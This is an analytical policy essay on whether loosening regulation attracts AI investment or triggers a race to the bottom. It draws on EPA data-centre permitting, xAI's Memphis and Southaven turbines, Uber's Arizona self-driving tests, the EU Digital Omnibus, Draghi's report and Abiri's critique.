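Under the Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution needs a New Source Review permit before construction and a Title V permit to operate. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under federal supervision. A developer first calculates the site's potential to emit, which is the amount its equipment could release running at full capacity all year. The strictest requirements apply if this total exceeds a threshold, even if actual emissions would be lower, as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains.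 The threshold is typically 100 or 250 tons a year of a pollutant, depending on the permit and the type of plant. It is lower where the air is already polluted. Above the threshold, a New Source Review permit generally requires modern pollution controls and evidence that the plant won't raise local air pollution above legal limits.

A developer can avoid this process by accepting an enforceable cap below the threshold. A turbine that emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour would emit about 131 tons if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, which exceeds a 100-ton threshold. If the developer accepts a limit of 6,000 hours, its potential emissions fall to 90 tons and the site becomes a "synthetic minor source", though the cap protects residents only if someone checks the hours.

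### What federal agencies have changed since 2025

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first changed what developers may build before they receive an air permit. Its existing rule prohibited foundations, underground pipework and other permanent construction on an emissions unit before a permit was issued, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Issues Air Permit Guidance to Speed Data Center Projects* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the agency issued guidance permitting early work on parts unrelated to air emissions, which it said would promote AI data centres. Developers can build a building's foundations, steel frame and outer walls, but cannot install the turbines, their foundations or related piping. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* estimates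 that this could save months.

The EPA proposed on 11 May 2026 to write this interpretation into its regulations. It had planned to propose the rule by January and finish it by September. The proposal leaves the requirements for polluting equipment unchanged, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). A group of states objected in comments submitted with the California Attorney General, arguing that the EPA was abandoning an approach almost fifty years old because of "unchecked support for AI".

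The change saves time but can weaken protection for residents, even though the turbines still need a permit. A company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building will press harder for approval, and a local agency may hesitate to refuse a permit if that would leave the building empty. The public also has less influence over where the plant goes. How much protection residents lose depends on how often agencies would otherwise have refused a permit or required a different site or design.

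On the same day, the EPA issued new guidance on Title V permits. The agency can now review a permit during the public comment period instead of afterwards, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). This shortens the wait without raising any emissions limit, but federal reviewers may start before they have seen what residents know about a site.

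An EPA rule on gas turbines took effect on 15 January 2026. It applies to turbines built, modified or reconstructed after 13 December 2024 and tightens some nitrogen oxide limits that dated from 2006, according to Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* (2026) called it significantly less strict than the EPA's 2024 proposal. The two descriptions are compatible because the first compares the rule with the 2006 limits and the second compares it with the proposal.

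The rule's treatment of temporary turbines is closer to a relaxation. It creates a separate category for small and medium temporary turbines, with a fuel input of up to 850 million British thermal units an hour, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). A turbine of that size could generate roughly 80 megawatts. If a temporary turbine stays in place for more than 24 months, the EPA will treat it as never having been temporary, so the owner will have broken the ordinary standards from the start. The final rule also exempts certain sources from Title V permits.

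A company that needs power quickly could run a data centre on temporary turbines for as long as two years while it waits for a grid connection, then remove them. The rules set a strong penalty for keeping the turbines longer, but an agency would have to enforce it against a data centre that might have no other power supply.

The EPA may also change which turbines count as mobile, which matters because stationary-source permits generally do not cover mobile machinery, such as portable engines. Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) noted in late May that the agency had not yet issued a new definition of a "mobile source turbine".

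### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, counted at least 35, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

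The county health department initially treated the turbines as temporary and exempt. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 of them, capping their yearly emissions at 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and just under 10 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Both caps are slightly below the major-source thresholds of 100 tons for an ordinary pollutant under Title V and 10 tons for a single hazardous one.

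xAI powered its second data centre, Colossus 2, with turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed and operated 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. The plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its figures describe potential rather than measured emissions. Even so, the figure for nitrogen oxides is more than 50 times the cap on the 15 turbines in Memphis.

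xAI replied that its turbines were mobile and needed no permit, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP couldn't pursue the suit over the government's objection, as Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reported. The government cited national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's model. If it had succeeded, the permit rules would have stayed the same while residents lost a way to enforce them.

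The court rejected the Justice Department's request on 19 October. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. Bot Mutiny points out that the judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law. A new federal definition of mobile turbines could help companies in later cases, though Brown based this ruling on the state's plan.

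Local people also gain from the data centres. In 2025 Memphis decided to reserve a quarter of the city property tax it collects from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles of the first site. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor announced that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven and create hundreds of permanent jobs. As with other data centres, residents gain far less than the amount announced.

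Unlike the Korean limit on hours, the permit requirement was probably a real constraint. xAI says it built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days, while a major-source permit alone can take a year or more. Electricity was the scarcest input, and running turbines without a permit let xAI get it sooner.

The Southaven site also complicates the two-country model, because its pollution reaches people in Memphis, who have no vote in Mississippi and receive none of its taxes. When a state decides how strictly to regulate such a plant, it can gain the investment while a neighbouring state bears part of the harm. Federal air rules exist partly to address this problem. When federal agencies relax them, a downwind city cannot rely on its own laws to replace the lost protection.

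### Arizona's opening to self-driving cars

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. Companies did not need a special permit. Arizona had no earlier rule on self-driving tests to relax, so its policy was mainly a choice not to regulate. The case is still useful because California had chosen to regulate these tests, and one company moved between the two states.

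Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the $150 permit that California required. Permit holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a human had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need the permit because a person monitored each car. California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded its fleet onto trucks bound for Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey promised "open arms and wide open roads".

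This was almost entirely diverted investment, since the cars and the testing programme already existed. Uber was also avoiding disclosure and oversight more than expense. It obtained a California permit in March 2017 but kept expanding in Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

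The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The human operator was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor management of safety risks and its weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. They recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a safety plan before testing, including measures against inattentive operators.

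California's permit might not have prevented the crash. California had approved Uber's cars a year earlier, and reports on human takeovers might not have revealed the delay in braking. Requiring the company to explain how it kept a lone operator alert would have addressed the danger more directly, but we can't tell whether a state had that requirement from the cost of its permit or the lack of one.

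Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona programme and cut about 300 jobs in May 2018, less than 18 months after the state won the investment from California. It agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020.

Other companies stayed, including Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and had been testing in the Phoenix area since 2016, before Uber's trucks arrived. Waymo launched a paid service in December 2018 and opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. Phoenix gained a lasting industry, and its residents got an early version of a service that may prove safer than human drivers. But wide roads and dry weather also helped attract the industry. By late 2025 Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 500 in Phoenix, so California's stricter permits had not kept it out of a larger market.

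### Federal exemptions for driverless vehicles

States decide who may drive or test on their roads, while federal standards govern how manufacturers build vehicles. Many of those standards assume a human driver and require equipment, such as mirrors, that a driverless vehicle may not need. To omit such equipment, a manufacturer can apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption, but must generally show that the vehicle would be about as safe as one that meets the standards. As of 2025, the law limited each exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year.

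NHTSA granted the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020, to the delivery company Nuro. Nuro's small robot carried no people, so omitting mirrors and a conventional windscreen put no occupants at risk. Decisions on other applications took years. General Motors applied for an exemption for a passenger vehicle without a steering wheel in 2022, but withdrew the application in 2024 before the agency had decided.

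The agency moved to speed up the process in 2025. A separate exemption programme for research and demonstrations had covered only imported vehicles, and in April the agency extended it to vehicles built in the United States. In June it promised to decide applications for commercial exemptions within months. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox received a demonstration exemption in August for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September. Zoox still needed a commercial exemption to charge passengers.

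In September 2025 NHTSA also announced plans to rewrite several standards for vehicles without manual controls. When the agency grants an exemption, it can limit the number of vehicles, demand crash data, and withdraw the exemption if a design proves dangerous. A permanent change to the standard would let manufacturers build as many vehicles as they could sell. This would not make passengers or pedestrians less safe if the change covered only mirrors that a driver would use, but for brakes and controls, safety would depend on whether the new standard tests how well the software does the driver's job.

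## The case that relaxing rules brings investment worth having

A rule that requires mirrors on a vehicle with no driver costs money and protects nobody. People who favour relaxing rules believe that many of those AI firms face are at least partly like this, and that governments could therefore attract investment by changing them while losing little protection.

### Draghi's argument

The most influential version of this case concerns Europe. The European Commission asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to explain why the EU economy was falling behind. Draghi (2024) reported in *The future of European competitiveness* that EU workers produced 95% as much as American workers in 1995 but less than 80% when he wrote. He blamed digital technology for most of the gap, since EU productivity growth outside the tech sector had roughly matched that of the United States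 over twenty years. AI start-ups in the EU received 6% of global AI start-up funding, compared with 61% for those in the United States.

Draghi named regulation as one of the causes. The EU has about 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and national governments often add their own requirements. Many EU laws set rules in advance for how firms operate, to prevent harm that might never occur. Draghi concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young companies may decide not to operate in the EU at all. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

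Those moves show that successful start-ups can leave, but not that they left because of strict rules. Draghi also blamed differences between national rules, which make it hard for companies to grow across the EU. A company that wants customers in all 27 member states could spend less complying with one strict rule than with 27 different lenient ones.

A year later, in a speech published as geopolitique.eu's *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi said more bluntly that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with US ones, and that legal uncertainty over public web data was delaying AI training. Euronews (2025) reported that he also wanted a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. He described "a radical simplification of GDPR" as one of the clearest demands of European companies. The European Commission's *Commission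 Staff Working Document* (2025) reports milder views from a group of business associations, consumer organisations and academics that the Commission heard from that July. Most of them thought the GDPR was balanced and broadly fit for purpose, and businesses warned that reopening the whole law could create new uncertainty.

### Four ways a rule can hold back investment

Many compliance costs are much the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose a legal review of training data costs €200,000 a year. That is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns €1 million, but only 0.02% for a company that earns €1 billion. The start-up has to charge more or grow more slowly, and investors who foresee this put their money elsewhere. Each extra set of rules adds to the cost. The US National Venture Capital Association warns in *Artificial Intelligence* that a patchwork of state laws could make it harder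 for start-ups to compete, raise capital and grow. The Trump administration has made the same argument for pre-empting state AI laws.

If fixed costs are the problem, a government can exempt small firms and keep the rule for large ones. Draghi recommended this for rules that only large companies can comply with. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, disagreed in *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), arguing that if policymakers find a rule too onerous for small firms, they should drop it for large ones too. A firm that outgrows an exemption does face a sudden rise in costs, but a rule can be worth its cost at a large firm even if it isn't at a small one. The €200,000 review costs €200 per person if the start-up holds data on 1,000 people, and a fifth of a cent per person if a large company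 holds data on 100 million.

Other rules restrict something an AI firm needs, such as training data or a permit to generate power. These restrictions lower the return on a project by making the inputs more expensive or delaying them. Suppose a data centre costs €1 billion to build and then earns €180 million a year for ten years. If the company's cost of capital is 10%, those earnings are worth about €1,106 million at the outset, which leaves a profit of €106 million. If a permit problem keeps the finished building closed for a year, the earnings are worth €1,005 million and almost all the profit disappears.

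Some of these delays come from regulatory uncertainty, which a government can reduce without weakening the rule. The European Commission acknowledged that companies had often asked for clearer guidance more than for different rules. But when a government loosens a data rule, the resulting investment is more likely to be new than diverted from other countries. The GDPR applies wherever the developer is based, so loosening it can make a product for the European market worth building without giving developers much reason to move.

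A third reason to expect investment is that AI firms gather in clusters. A laboratory attracts engineers, some of whom leave to found companies. Investors then open offices nearby, and the next laboratory can hire people who already live there. A government that wins the first laboratory by relaxing a rule may therefore keep the industry even if neighbours later relax theirs. Draghi counts four of the world's ten leading innovation clusters in the United States, three in China and none in the EU. Clustering can work against a government that relaxes late, because engineers and investors have already settled elsewhere. It applies much less to data centres, which employ few people once they open.

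Finally, some rules written before modern AI forbid uses that harm nobody. Lawmakers often regulate a harm indirectly, through something easier to observe, and new technology can make that thing a poor sign of harm. The EU's 2009 cookie rule, for example, generally requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a visitor's device, even just to count visitors. Draghi pointed to a newer example, the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some leading models had already passed that amount in 2024. Draghi's example is weaker, because lawmakers wanted those duties to cover the most capable models.

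ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* makes the same case about poorer countries that copied the GDPR. It credits Kenya's earlier, relaxed approach with helping technology start-ups raise more than $1 billion between 2012 and 2018. Those figures end before Kenya adopted its data protection law in 2019, so they cannot show whether investment then fell. ITIF also cites a study that found digital trade rose by up to 14% for countries whose privacy laws the EU had accepted as equivalent to its own. ITIF complains that few poorer countries obtain this status, but the finding also suggests that strict rules can bring business.

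### Where the €5 billion comes from

The Commission's estimate for the Digital Omnibus comes from an annex to its working document, which lists the savings for businesses from each measure. The total is the one-off savings plus three years of the annual savings.

| Change | Annual saving | One-off saving | Total by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners | €820m | none | €2,460m |
| Changes to the AI Act | €429m | none | €1,288m |
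| Lighter rules for existing cloud contracts | none | €1,016m | €1,016m |
| Data sharing, incident reporting and other changes | €86m | €28m | €287m |
| All changes (rounded) | €1,336m | €1,044m | €5,051m |

Cookie banners account for almost half of the total estimated saving. The Commission expected about 50% of European websites to stop needing them. It estimated that a banner costs €1,200 per website, which is a 2014 figure of €900 adjusted for inflation. More than half of the AI Act saving comes from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The total includes nothing for letting firms train AI on personal data, the part of the package with the clearest connection to AI investment, because the Commission could not put a precise figure on the GDPR changes.

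The working document's introduction gives the saving as at least €5 billion, but the annex gives it as at most €5 billion. The annex is more accurate because the total uses the top of each range. Using the bottom gives about €4.6 billion. The estimate assumes that the changes apply from early 2027. About three-quarters of the total depends on the data part, which the EU is still negotiating, and each year of delay reduces the saving by about €0.9 billion.

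Cutting paperwork frees staff and lawyers for more useful work, but that gain is different from attracting investment. A company that no longer needs a cookie banner saves money whether or not it invests, so the return on its next project stays the same. The saving could still help a firm that is short of cash or deciding whether to start up. Foreign companies with European visitors also save, without moving to Europe.

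The saving, which averages €1.7 billion a year, is also small beside Europe's investment needs. Draghi estimated that the EU needs an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). Even if firms invested every euro they saved, they would cover about 0.2% of that. The Commission has other simplification packages under way. *Speech by President von der Leyen* (2026) put the savings from all twelve at about €17 billion a year, of which governments and Parliament had agreed €6 billion.

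### Competition as a check on bad rules

An older argument holds that competition between governments is useful in itself. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the American economist Charles Tiebout argued that people show local governments which public services they want by moving. If many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, households can choose the one they prefer, and a town that taxes too much for the services it provides loses residents. By extension, a government that keeps a costly and useless rule loses firms, which gives it a reason to reconsider. The legal scholar Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that US states competing to register companies had to offer laws that served shareholders, because investors would otherwise pay less for the shares.

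Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from, and that one town's decisions do not affect another's residents. AI firms choosing a site come fairly close to meeting the first three conditions, but the people whom the rules protect often do not. Families living near xAI's turbines in Southaven, for example, cannot relocate as easily as xAI can. The pollution also crosses a state border, which violates the fourth condition. If firms can leave and residents cannot, a government gives more weight to the investment a rule might drive away than to the protection it provides.

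Competition can also remove good rules. In the two-country example, it eliminates every rule worth less than 17, but the countries together gain only from dropping rules worth less than 5. The gap comes from investment that one country diverts from the other, so competition is a reliable way to remove bad rules only where it diverts little investment.

### The missing impact assessment

Critics object that the Commission asserted the benefits of its package without fully assessing its effects. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) argues that the Commission counted what companies would save and ignored what others would lose. For example, some companies would no longer have to register AI systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. This would save each company about €100, or €148,500 in total, but authorities could spend more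 than that finding the systems. Like noyb, the Centre doubts that European firms would gain the most.

The Commission replied that it did not need a full assessment because the changes were technical and preserved existing protections. It also started a wider review of how the EU's digital rules work together. Draghi's report offers a stronger reply. It says the EU has no common method for weighing the costs and benefits of new laws, and that Parliament and the national governments have no method for measuring the effects of their own amendments. Critics are therefore demanding a more thorough assessment of the relaxation than lawmakers required for the original rules, and firms keep paying to comply with those rules while officials study them.

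That criticism of how the EU made the rules is fair, but it is a poor reason to change them in the same way. Draghi himself called for a thorough assessment of how digital regulation affects small companies, and for all EU institutions to apply one method to new laws and amendments.

The Commission's claim that the changes are technical also conflicts with its prediction that the AI-training provision would "significantly bolster AI innovation". A provision that only removes legal doubt would bring a limited benefit, while one that opens up new data would take away some of people's protection, and the Commission should estimate that loss.

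Researchers can estimate some of the value of protection in euros. The working document cites research by France's data protection authority, which found that the GDPR had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses by making firms invest more in cybersecurity. The figure covers the whole law and only one type of benefit, so it does not measure what people would lose from the Omnibus.

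### What the view must show

In the model, supporters of relaxing rules claim that new investment, g, exceeds the value of protection, p. Cheaper compliance and faster access to data or permits increase g. For rules that forbid harmless uses, p is close to zero, so even a little new investment justifies a change. Clustering mostly increases diverted investment, s, because one country's cluster often grows by drawing investment away from another country. It increases g only to the extent that firms produce more together than apart.

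The model leaves out compliance savings, which also count in favour of relaxation. The Digital Omnibus would save just under €4 a year per EU resident, based on a population of about 450 million. If residents value the protection they would lose at more than that, relaxation is worthwhile only if new investment makes up the difference.

Supporters can reasonably say that Europe has hardly tried their programme. By July 2026 the EU had fully implemented 15.7% of Draghi's 383 recommendations, according to an index that Xinhua cited. For now, their evidence has to come from other places and earlier rule changes. Supporters would need to show that places that relaxed a rule gained more investment than similar places that kept it, and that the extra investment was not just diverted from a neighbour. They would also have to show that clearer guidance or an exemption for small firms, which could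 preserve more protection, would not have attracted most of the same investment.

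## The case that relaxing rules starts a race to the bottom

People who fear a race to the bottom worry because they think relaxing rules does attract firms. If one government draws a laboratory away from a neighbour by relaxing a rule, the neighbour can relax its own rule to win the laboratory back.

### The belief that Abiri attacks

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), where he criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until its companies have won the AI race. He writes mainly about the United States and China, which compete for technological and military power more than for data centres. US Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". China's regulators dropped a general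 licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, although they kept security assessments and content controls.

Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence on the first assumption comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best US model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. Yet private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri explains that know-how spreads quickly because developers publish many of their models, researchers change employers and computing costs fall.

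The gap has since moved up and down. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) put the US lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and reported that it had stayed in single digits over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The two series evidently measure different things.

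These percentages mean little because the Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. In March, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. By the standard chess formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. Stanford HAI also warns that a high rating may partly reflect a developer's efforts to tailor its model to the Arena.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

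So each advance spreads within months, but the United States has stayed ahead by making new ones. Abiri is right that a burst of speed doesn't give a country a permanent advantage, but a government could still value a lead it has to keep renewing. His figures also have little bearing on competition for investment, because a data centre keeps generating local tax revenue after foreign models catch up.

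### Whether rules slow companies down

Abiri claims that investment "flows toward regulated markets, not away from them". Part of his evidence is the UK financial regulator's sandbox, a scheme like the one South Korea used for AI projects. Firms in the sandbox raised 15% more money, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The second figure is only a correlation, and the firms that finished probably had better products to begin with. A sandbox also usually lifts some normal rules, so its success is better evidence for careful exemptions than for strict regulation.

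He also cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would make the market grow. Clear but lenient rules might have pleased them just as much. He gives the US drug regulator as another example. Its median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but companies gained from fixed deadlines and a better-funded regulator, not from stricter rules.

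Some of Abiri's evidence points the other way. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment, a delay almost as long as China's average lag behind the United States. Once regulators had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. Abiri also accepts that US banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His examples support the modest claim that a quick and predictable regulator need not slow companies much, but they do not show that investors prefer strict countries.

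### Whether speed makes a country safer

On safety, Abiri expects cheap fake videos and automated cyberattacks in the near term, and argues that the main defences depend on regulation: labels showing where content came from, disclosure duties and legal liability. Within a few years, he thinks, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Later, companies racing to build systems more capable than people might release one that nobody can control.

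Much of this argument is a forecast, and some of the supporting detail is wrong. For instance, Abiri writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta released that model openly. The model that leaked was the original LLaMA, in 2023.

Many specialists share the general concern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competition between AI developers or states tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without further precautions, and a 5% to 10% chance if governments and companies took practical ones. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. These estimates are opinions about the race to build AI, not about relaxing rules, but the drop suggests the experts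 thought precautions would help.

Abiri's first and third arguments are in tension. If AI capabilities cross borders within months, one country's safety rule cannot keep those capabilities from its enemies for long. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. A national rule can therefore delay some dangers, but it cannot prevent them unless other countries adopt similar rules. Abiri therefore calls for international oversight as well as domestic rules.

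### How companies exploit differences between countries

Abiri focuses on rivalry between states. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give companies a larger role by treating AI regulation as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company can leave the market as a last resort.

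Governments also compete with each other for AI companies, which gives the companies two strategies. One is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to a country with lighter rules. The other is regulatory capture, in which it persuades a government to write or enforce rules in the industry's interest. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French AI company Mistral has partly achieved regulatory capture in the EU, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator.

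Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation rather than a simple race to the bottom, with governments keeping their own rules on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperating where they benefit. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the journal version of the argument, describes a trade-off in which different national rules invite arbitrage, but closing borders to prevent it cuts companies off from the savings of a world market. Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies could persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. The result would look like a race to the bottom, even if no government had been reacting to another.

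### How a race would run

A race to the bottom starts when a company says it may invest elsewhere and the government relaxes a rule. Rival governments cite the change and relax their own rules, and the first government relaxes its rules further to recover its advantage.

In the two-country model, this happens when the value of protection exceeds new investment but is less than new and diverted investment combined. The earlier example had diverted investment of 12 and new investment of 5, so a government acting alone gains 17 by relaxing a rule. Now suppose it can relax a rule in four stages and gives up the least valuable protection first.

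| Stage | Protection lost | Net gain from moving alone | Net result for each if both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | +14 | +2 |
| Second | 8 | +9 | −3 |
| Third | 15 | +2 | −10 |
| Fourth | 22 | −5 | −17 |

Both governments go through the first three stages of relaxing their rules, because at each stage a government that moves alone comes out ahead. They stop before the fourth, so some rules remain even at the "bottom". Each country ends up 11 worse off than at the start. If they had agreed to stop after the first stage, each would have been 2 better off.

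Regulatory capture can produce similar results without a race. Suppose no investment can move between the countries, but lobbying leads a government to count only half of what people lose. It will take the second stage because it counts a loss of 4 against a gain of 5, although the real loss is 8. So weak rules in two countries do not prove that they competed.

### Whether governments copy each other

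The third step, in which governments cite a rival's relaxation, is the best evidence of a race. One example is from UK copyright law, which protects authors rather than workers or data subjects. In June 2022 the government proposed letting companies copy protected works to extract data for any purpose, including training AI. In its paper, it noted that the EU, Japan and Singapore already had exceptions for such copying, and that these encouraged AI developers to locate there. Ministers dropped the plan in early 2023 after the creative industries objected.

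In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, defended the repeal of the previous president's AI order by saying that the order had held back US companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Abiri points out that China had adopted binding rules on generative AI in 2023. Governments can evidently relax their rules in response to leniency they wrongly assume in a rival, as well as in response to the rival's actual laws.

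Most of the other official statements that Abiri collects refer to China's technology, not to any particular rule that China relaxed. They show that politicians fear falling behind, which is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than a government changing a rule because another government changed the same one.

Shared lobbying could explain many of the similarities. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that burdensome state laws could weaken the country's competitiveness. Less than three weeks later it told the British government that AI investment would flow to countries whose rules encourage development. If both governments had then relaxed their rules, neither would have needed to copy the other. Wei, Ezell and colleagues argue in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry has gained extensive influence over US discussions of AI rules, and warn that this influence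 could put private interests above public ones.

Governments may also reach the same conclusion independently. Japan, South Korea and the EU's national governments backed looser privacy rules for AI between July and October 2026, and officials in all three talked about competitiveness. But they chose quite different designs, and the EU proposal dates from November 2025. This suggests a shared belief, or similar pressure from companies, more than imitation.

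The timing of a decision can mislead people about its cause. On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. On the same day, the European Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Officials must have prepared the programme before Vance spoke, so his speech did not cause the decision, though earlier American pressure may have contributed.

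Researchers could separate the three explanations by comparing the details of each rule change. If a government is imitating a rival, it would relax the same rule after the rival did, and the evidence would be stronger if it cited the rival's move as a reason. If shared lobbying is the cause, the new laws would resemble what companies asked for in each capital. If governments merely share a belief, they would relax rules even where no rival has done so and no large company has asked.

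### Threats to leave

The first objection to the race argument is that companies often threaten to leave and then stay. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin.

Some companies do withdraw. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. A company that withholds a product gives up customers but may keep its local offices. Moving a laboratory, by contrast, does not free the company from rules that apply to everything sold in the country, so a threat to relocate over such rules is less believable. Companies also cite reasons other than rules, as when Anthropic told the US government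 in March 2025 that developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough energy.

People who fear a race answer that a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose companies threaten ten governments that they will go elsewhere unless rules are relaxed. Six governments give in, four refuse, and one of those four loses the company. Companies carried out only one threat in ten, but a government that refuses faces a one-in-four risk. Governments that give in never find out whether the company was bluffing. If it was, they have given up protection without attracting any investment, not even investment that would have gone to a neighbour.

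This answer is sound, but it changes the argument, because the race then depends on what governments believe about investment rather than how much would move. Better information could slow such a race without a treaty.

### Governments also copy strict rules

Strict rules can spread too. When the EU required a common charging socket, Apple switched its phones to USB-C worldwide, since making different versions would have cost more. South Korea's own general AI law was fully in force by August 2026, when the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*). In December, EU and South Korean officials jointly warned that AI was creating new risks to fundamental rights (Kumar, 2026, *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era*).

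Those who fear a race to the bottom can accept all of this. Strict rules spread most easily when they apply to products, and a company cannot escape such rules by moving. They worry more about rules on local operations, such as limits on working hours. The same government can also be strict in one field and lenient in another. South Korea loosened its privacy law for AI in the month the EU's enforcement began.

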